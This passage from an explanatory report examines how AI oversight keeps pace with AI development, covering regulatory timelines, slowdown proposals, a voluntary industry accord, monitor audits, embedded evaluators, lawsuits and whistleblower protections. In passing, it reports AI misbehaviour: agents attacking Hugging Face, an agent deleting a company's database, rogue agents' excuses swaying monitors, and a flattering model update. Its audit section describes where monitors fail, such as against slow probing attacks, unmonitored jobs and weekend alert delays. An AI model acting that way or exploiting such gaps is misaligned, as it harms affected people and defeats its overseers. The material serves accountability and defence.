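| 2% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 30% | 24% |

The number of versions that changed something important matters more than the total number of versions. A regulator could ask for a short set of tests after each update and save the full assessment for those with important changes. However, developers don't always know which updates those are. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, but had to withdraw it within days.

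### How long NIST and the EU took

The field changed while NIST was preparing its document on monitoring. NIST staff held workshops in April and May 2025, stopped adding papers in June, and published the document on 6 March 2026. Rao and colleagues had consulted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to help draft the categories, but by publication OpenAI alone had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A system updated every six weeks would have changed six or seven times between the last workshop and publication. The June deadline also excluded the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness, so the document relies on the 2024 edition.

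The delay probably did less damage than these dates suggest, because the document mostly describes obstacles that still existed in March, such as scattered logs and the risk to privacy. A ranking of models or a recommendation of one detection tool would have become outdated much faster.

The workshop participants had trouble keeping up in their own organisations. One described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" while checking, before staff used each new feature, that someone could monitor it and that it complied with policy. A hospital might find, for example, that its AI note-taker has started suggesting diagnoses. Another asked how to keep documentation up to date as the system changed. A third complained that months can pass before an organisation approves a study or a new employee can start work, which would delay even a team that knew what to measure.

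Human review also gets harder as activity grows. Rao and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's warning that human monitors may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems at scale. If a service has 200 reviewers and its traffic doubles every year, it will need 1,600 reviewers after three years, unless it cuts the share of conversations they review to an eighth of its current level.

The EU took far longer over the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the duties for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them.

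But those added rules have applied since August 2025, over two years before the high-risk duties in the original proposal, so new technology can't explain most of the delay. Other governments have moved much faster. China's rules on AI companions took effect about seven months after the draft was published, and the US order against Fable 5 took effect immediately, though without public consultation.

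### Three different kinds of speed

People who say that AI moves too fast for oversight may mean that models improve quickly, that companies keep updating deployed systems, or that agents act in seconds. Each kind of speed makes a different part of oversight harder.

| What is fast | Example | What it strains | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improve | Models went from barely writing code to writing most of it at major AI companies in four years | Tests, standards and legal thresholds that experts wrote for weaker models | More time to write new ones, or rules that don't depend on a model's abilities |
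| Companies update systems in use | OpenAI unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning in one ChatGPT setting | Assessments, documentation and the baselines for measuring drift | Notice of each change, with short tests after it |
| Agents act | An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds | Human decisions and manual shutdowns | Limits on permissions, and automatic checks before an action |

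How fast an AI system acts and how often its developer changes it can vary separately. A bank could keep an agent on the same version for two years, and the agent could still empty an account in seconds. A chatbot might draft only one letter a day for a lawyer, even if its developer changes it every week. Slowing the release of new models would give experts time to write better tests, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's data.

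Agents also complicate the middle row of the table. Rao and colleagues quote Naihin and colleagues, who observe that both agents and their environment can change. A travel agent's booking system may start making mistakes because an airline has redesigned its website, even though nobody has updated the system. A regulator that required notice of every update would receive no notice of this.

### Whether the law has to keep up

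Some legal scholars think the image of a race between law and technology is misleading. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), breaks the complaint that law lags behind technology into four problems: a new technology may need special rules, people may be unsure how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. Technology can change a great deal without causing any of these problems; for example, a law against poisoning a city's water does not need an amendment when someone invents a new pump.

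Oversight is more likely to keep pace if legislators write duties about outcomes. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, for instance, depends on deaths, damage and breaches of rights, so it will still make sense if developers abandon today's methods. The Act's test for systemic risk is more fragile because it presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 calculations. If better methods halve the computing needed every year, and a model takes 4 × 10^25 calculations to train today, an equally capable model will take only half the threshold in three years. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, but only after somebody notices the problem.

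A rule about outcomes may apply only after harm has happened, so it may not cover near misses. A rule that requires only "reasonable precautions" can apply earlier, but it leaves the details to technical standards. Manheim and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, think standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. With general wording, the legislature therefore doesn't have to amend the law, but whoever keeps the standards current has more work.

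Another reply is that existing law already applies to AI. In 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT under a regulation that took effect in 2018. Negligence law also adapts without amendment, since the standard of reasonable care can rise as better safeguards become common. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that new rules should not weaken this liability, but that liability alone is not enough.

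He is probably right on both points. Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion takes a risk that could do $300 billion of damage, it can lose at most a sixth of that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. Existing law also fits some problems badly, as the dispute over whether chatting with Fable 5 counts as an export showed.

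The most hopeful reply is that better models will make better monitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. Unlike human review, automated monitoring can grow with traffic. If monitors use 20% as much computing as the work they check, as OpenAI estimates, they will still use about 20% when that work grows tenfold.

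The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's monitor caught the September incident quickly. But GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and rogue agents' excuses often swayed the models that METR's investigators used. Better models can therefore help both the monitor and the agent it watches. They do little to speed up the staff who decide how to respond to an alert.

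### A rule that approves changes in advance

The US medical regulator, the FDA, has a procedure designed for software that keeps changing. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, but in December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains how the procedure applies to AI software.

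1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol says what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results a new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and tell users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how it will control the risks.
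4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. After approval, the manufacturer can release a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes.
6. If the change is not in the plan, or the version fails, the manufacturer can't rely on the plan to release it.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows it to release a retrained version if that version finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans and wrongly reports a bleed in no more than 5% of the clear scans. The second version finds 94% and is wrong on 4% of the clear scans, so the company releases it the same week. The third finds 95% but is wrong on 7%, so the company holds it back. The fourth also looks for skull fractures, which is outside the plan, so the company has to apply again.

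The FDA does its slow review once, before the changes, and each later update needs only the tests. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a change that the provider specified at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification. This rule could have covered the overnight retraining in Ferrario's example of the program that sorts emergency patients, but not the changes that the hospital's engineers made on their own.

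General-purpose models are harder to fit into a change control plan because they have no single purpose. The brain-scan company can say what its software is for and what a correct answer is. OpenAI would have to do this for tax advice, poetry, computer code and conversations about grief, and a change meant for one may affect the others. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed under a plan with the tests that OpenAI required in April 2025, because none of them measured flattery.

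The procedure might still suit parts of an AI system. A developer could specify in advance how it will update a classifier that blocks requests for malware, with limits on missed attacks and false alarms. A bank could do the same for a chatbot that only answers questions about overdrafts, though the model's developer would also need to tell the bank before changing the model.

### The proposal to slow development

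If oversight can't go much faster, another option is to slow the technology. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its initial 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask for an immediate slowdown, the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

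Supporters of a slowdown wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each company gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

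An agreement could change this by fining a company that races. If the fine is 2 and the company is caught with probability *c*, racing against a rival that slows down is worth 4 − 2*c*. Slowing down is worth 3, so it is the better choice only if *c* is above one half. An agreement to slow down therefore depends on somebody being able to monitor the companies' internal work.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and because a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.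 Companies would keep training models but take more time to make them safe. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

In November, Amodei added a more precise proposal, which *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

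Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's own model to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, the six-week delay in training would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The results also depend on the group's views about how AI will speed up research, which nobody can yet check. Still, they suggest that the longer wait would delay dangerous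 abilities by months, whereas Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. He therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period reduces only one of the three kinds of speed. It limits how a developer uses a new model in its own research, so the developer could still update its public chatbot every week, and an agent could still delete a database in seconds.

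President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, adding that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). The argument about winning is strong against the United States alone halting for several years, but much weaker against a measure that delays it by a few months, provided the American lead is longer than that. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead, but these make agreement with China harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

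Trump's dismissal of the danger is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack did little economic damage. Amodei's prediction that a similar group of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months is unproven.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's pauses that summer also show that companies sometimes stop without an agreement. But a company that delays a model on its own is responding to a danger it has already found, and it bears the delay alone while its rivals continue. David Sacks made the argument more bluntly, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was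 to agree not to build it, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported. An agreement between two companies would leave out everyone else, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. The investor Michael Burry called it self-serving because a slowdown helps companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A company's motives don't make its argument false, but they are a good reason not to let it set the pace. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by giving an agency the power to extend the wait. To use that power well, the agency would have to judge a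 new model within 60 to 90 days (about nine to 13 weeks), so a 26-week assessment would arrive too late.

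## How developers are held to account for their oversight

Whoever decides how fast AI is developed needs to know whether companies' safeguards work, and most of the evidence so far comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, sets its own target for raising alerts and decides what to publish about how often it meets that target. A company is accountable for its safety claims when it has to defend them to someone who can check them.

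Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose an agency's mistakes and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information.

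By this definition, publishing a report is not enough to make a developer accountable. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face was detailed, but its readers could not question the company or look at the records behind it. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days in OpenAI's offices could do both to some extent. Their visit came closer to accountability, though they could not penalise anyone.

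### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document in which the companies promise four layers of controls. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for implementing it, CNA (2026) reported.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December |
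|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an outsider assess the controls, monitoring and detection | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
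| Board committee | To have independent directors read the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company also sets its own standards, so one might require its monitors to catch 95% of planned attacks and another only 70%, and both could pass. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may eventually help.

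The accord also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to the National Law Review, the document also does not specify who qualifies as independent, what an auditor must report or whether the public will see any of it.

The board committee is the forum with the most power, since directors can usually dismiss a chief executive. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a company's monitors miss a third of attempted break-ins, and the company plans to release a model in April. The directors could delay the release or accept a promise to improve the monitors by summer. Either would comply with the accord, and outsiders might never learn of the decision.

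### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to their speed. If the companies meet the deadlines, they will have hired auditors within 93 days of signing, whereas the EU has taken years over its duties for high-risk systems. The companies also know more than officials about how to monitor their models, and a detailed law could soon require the wrong tests. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

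Part of the speed comes from leaving out difficult decisions. Legislators would have had to decide who may audit, what counts as failure and what happens after a failure, and the companies might have fought over each of these. The argument from technical knowledge is better, but it supports letting companies choose their methods, not letting them skip the audit. A law could require effective controls and independent tests and leave the technical details to companies and auditors, a possibility the National Law Review also raises. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

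Voluntary rules are still useful while there is no law, because they let auditors practise and produce evidence about which tests work. A public promise can also have some legal force, because a company that falsely claims to have carried out an audit may be deceiving its customers.

### How an auditor would test a monitoring system

An auditor first has to find out which activity the company monitors. The auditor can get a list of computing jobs from the company's billing records, which the company keeps for purposes other than the audit. If those records show 12,000 jobs in a month and the monitoring system has records of 10,800, coverage is 90%. The unmonitored 10% deserves the most attention because harm can start there. None of OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

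The auditor can then plant test cases, such as a scripted agent that tries to copy a file of fake passwords out of a research network. The staff on call should not know which alerts are tests, and the monitor's developers should not see the cases beforehand.

| Planted case | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 100 | 99 | 1% |
| Destructive commands | 100 | 98 | 2% |
| Slow probing over several days | 100 | 73 | 27% |
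| All | 300 | 270 | 10% |

The overall figure of 10% hides a serious weakness against slow attacks, so the auditor should report each type separately. If incidents are equally common in monitored and unmonitored jobs, the company would catch

0.90 (coverage) × 0.90 (share caught) = 81% of them.

That estimate also applies only to the auditor's mix of cases, and real incidents might include more of the slow kind. A monitor that misses 1% of cases like the auditor's still has about a 5% chance of catching all 300, so a perfect score is good evidence only that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of the kinds of cases the auditor thought of.

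Reading real records can reveal problems that nobody thought of, but it gives a much less precise estimate of the monitor's catch rate than planting cases does. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions and correctly flags 400 problems. The auditor reads 2,000 of the unflagged sessions at random and finds one more. This suggests that the monitor missed about 500, but with only one case found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 2,800. The monitor's catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 97%. An auditor needs both random reading to discover new kinds of problem and planted cases to measure how well the monitor catches them.

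Auditors should measure alert times from when the planted agent first misbehaves, and should publish the slowest times and when they occurred alongside the median and average. Suppose staff receive 18 of 20 drill alerts within ten minutes, but the other two drills begin late on Saturday and nobody sees the alerts until Monday morning, 33 hours later. The median time is at most ten minutes and the average is about three and a half hours. Neither figure shows that an agent could run freely for most of a weekend.

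Last, the auditor picks some past alerts and follows each one through the company's records. The records should show who received the alert, what they decided and why, when they acted, and whether anyone confirmed that the action had worked. This check could have exposed the 27 June decision to let the ExploitGym test continue.

Accountants distinguish an audit, which verifies a company's statements, from assurance, which also examines how the company produced them, partly by talking to employees. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assurance process for AI, with interview questions for everyone involved, a scoring guide and a report template. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts about it. The process found problems specific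 to each system, but the trials were small, and the researchers call the evidence early. They also observe that AI audits rarely lead to accountability. An auditor can discover that a monitor misses slow attacks, but somebody else usually has to make the company fix it.

### Who pays and who is qualified

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it with a more lenient one. This has gone badly in financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Even so, in 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had gathered too little evidence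 for its opinion. The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. But financial auditing has established rules and trained staff, which AI auditing still lacks.

Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned randomly chosen auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire auditors, though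 that body would need to know enough to choose good ones.

Good auditors are scarce because much of the knowledge they need comes from working at one of the few companies that train the largest models. The same small organisations therefore keep appearing. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict rules against past ties would exclude many of the best candidates, but loose rules would let people audit former colleagues they might want to work for again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for outside assessors.

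### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits of AI developers a legal requirement, an obligation the White House accord lacks. A developer that must be audited can't avoid a strict auditor by going without one, but it may still be able to choose a more lenient one. The rules for auditors therefore matter as much as the duty to hire them.

AB 1405, one of two California bills on AI auditors, would require them to enrol with a state agency and would let people report their misconduct to it. This could stop an auditor who concealed problems at one company from moving to another unnoticed, although enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

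California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would give them a strong reason to be audited, and a private organisation can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a certificate would provide the defence even if the audit was weak, so developers might look for the least demanding organisation. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many of the highest ratings proved far too generous.

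The state could reduce this risk by withdrawing approval from careless certifiers and denying the defence to any developer that hid evidence from its certifier. Without such conditions, the bill could make developers less accountable in court in exchange for an audit from which the public learns very little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also can't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to alerts. The company could also control what evaluators published. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve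 METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company's first such evaluators, a team from METR, had started work. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

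OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but on narrower terms.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | It needs approval to publish |
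| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
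| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that, 65 days later, none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

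OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. There are good reasons for some of the limits, since an evaluator who sees trade secrets could take them to a competitor, and an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But a rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks would deal with the risk of error without requiring OpenAI to know who is talking to whom.

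In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they break Altman's promise. His most important criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. In that case and in the September incident, the slowest steps came after staff had seen an alert, so an evaluator who studies only the models and monitors could miss the company's main weakness.

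Some security specialists also doubt that such small teams can do the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is right that they can't read everything, but they don't need to if they can choose records at random from the whole company. A random sample of a few hundred gives a similar margin of error whether the company has 10,000 records or ten million. But if the company decides which records they can sample, their results apply only to those records.

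Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. They can publish criticism and publicly object to redactions, which matters to a company that markets itself as careful. Apollo can likewise explain how limits on its access affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". A company could still end the arrangement after a bad report.

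### Hearings and investigations

A parliament can hold a company to account without a planned audit. OpenAI faced a hearing in Australia in October 2026, the month after it told the government about the Medicare incident.

Legislators can best use such a hearing to ask about what the published dates leave out, such as which day in August OpenAI found out and who then decided when to tell the government. Its delay in reporting would be hard to defend if it found out at the start of the month, but if it found out at the end, legislators should spend more of their time on why no monitor had noticed since June. They could also ask how many other government websites the company had searched its records for, since it could truthfully report only one incident if it had looked for only one.

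Legislators can question a company in public, but they often can't check its answers. They may lack the expertise to recognise an evasive answer, and an Australian committee can't in practice compel executives who stay in the United States to testify. Committees can't fine anyone, but they can recommend a law, embarrass the company or persuade ministers to reconsider its contracts, all of which are consequences in Bovens's sense. These work best on a company that wants to keep selling to that government. Hearings would be more useful if an independent engineer could inspect the logs first.

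An agency usually has more power to get the facts. In the United States, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand internal documents and sworn testimony, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. If a company had told customers that it monitored every agent while leaving thousands unmonitored, the documents could reveal it. But the FTC generally investigates in private, often for years, so the public may learn nothing until it sues or settles. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

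### Lawsuits

Courts can impose the heaviest consequences. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the state may be counting many events that harmed nobody. Still, the earlier table of public disclosures lists only five cases involving OpenAI. If the state can support even half of its figure, most of the company's incidents had not been made public.

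The court can order OpenAI to hand over records and its staff to answer questions under oath. That could reveal how they handled other alerts like the one on 27 June. But a company can fight such orders, and many cases end in a settlement that keeps the records private.

In a private lawsuit, the injured person has to show that the company's conduct caused the harm. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025 over GPT-4o's effect on users. The conversation may survive on the user's account, but any evidence that the company knew of a danger and ignored it is in the company's own files. Suing over weak monitoring is even harder. A patient harmed by a chatbot's bad advice would have to show that a reasonable monitor would have caught it in time, and without common standards it is difficult to define "reasonable". Audits could help. If audits show that several companies can catch 95% of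 a certain kind of failure within an hour, a company that catches 40% will have trouble calling its own system reasonable.

### Protection for employees who speak up

All these forums depend on somebody telling them what to investigate, and employees often know first. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during outside work on safety. Boise State Public Radio reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. All three later criticised the terms OpenAI offered its new evaluators.

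Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to punish someone who gives away its secrets. But even justified dismissals may frighten other employees, and few people will talk freely to an evaluator if they are unsure what they are allowed to say and have seen colleagues lose their jobs.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the gravest safety risks who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have the authority to address the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to outside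 evaluators such as METR or Apollo. The threshold is also high. An engineer who thinks the night shift ignores too many alerts may have information an auditor needs but be unable to show that the problem endangers public safety.

In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, but it too covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a company can run its monitors badly for a long time without breaking a law.

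Legislators could close part of this gap by protecting employees who make any honest report about safety to an evaluator the company has agreed to admit. The evaluator would already have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company would risk little. Employees would not have to decide whether a worrying pattern of ignored alerts was illegal before reporting it.

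## Whether the gap in oversight calls for public deliberation

An auditor can establish that a company's monitors miss one attack in ten, but not whether that rate is acceptable. The company, a regulator or a legislature could decide that. Some political theorists and AI researchers want members of the public to take part directly through organised discussions, known as public deliberation, in which they hear evidence, weigh reasons and reach a considered judgement.

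### The argument for deliberation

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can now fully monitor and control the AI systems in use.
2. Companies and governments use them anyway, which imposes risks on people who did not choose them.
3. How much risk to accept, and who may stop a system, are questions of value as well as fact.
4. The people affected should help to settle such questions.
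5. Therefore the public should deliberate about them.

Stein and Dunlop defended the first premise in 2024, writing that neither AI companies nor governments had grasped how AI was affecting society. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares today's AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests, agreed speed limits or a shared definition of a car. As worded, though, the premise is too weak to support the argument. Nobody fully monitors cars either, yet few people want a public assembly on every new car. The argument needs the stronger claim that the remaining risk is large, or that nobody can say how large it is. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that the risk is uncertain than that it is large, because OpenAI did not foresee the attack, but the economic damage was small.

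The second premise is true of some people and not others. PocketOS chose to use a coding agent, but its customers did not choose the 30-hour outage. Hugging Face and the administrator of the German wiki had no say in what OpenAI's agents did to them. People who use a chatbot have accepted some of the risk, although users of GPT-4o in April 2025 did not know that the model had changed. People have even less choice with public services, since someone having a heart attack can't look for an emergency line that uses different software.

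A small calculation shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a developer can set a classifier in two ways. The strict setting stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and blocks 1,000 harmless ones. The lenient setting stops 80 and blocks 100. The strict setting stops 15 more dangerous requests but blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each additional dangerous request stopped. Two engineers who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether stopping one more dangerous request justifies blocking 60 harmless ones.

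The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Researchers in technology assessment, which studies the likely effects of new technologies on society, also make value judgements when they choose which harms to count. Daniel Fiorino argued in *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990) that experts should therefore not decide alone which risks a society accepts. By then, Denmark's Board of Technology was putting questions about new technologies to panels of laypeople.

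The political theorist Robert Goodin defends the fourth premise in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, but admits that, taken literally, this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. On AI governance, the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues more modestly that choices about agents' autonomy and oversight are already being made by default, and that AI companies should not make them alone.

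The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. People can also influence a decision by voting, suing or answering a poll, so supporters of deliberation have to show that it adds something. They usually answer that a voter has to choose between parties on many issues at once, while someone answering a poll may never have heard the evidence. Whether deliberation does better depends on how organisers run it.

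### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study an issue and recommend what to do about it. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one with the University of Geneva in November 2025 and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

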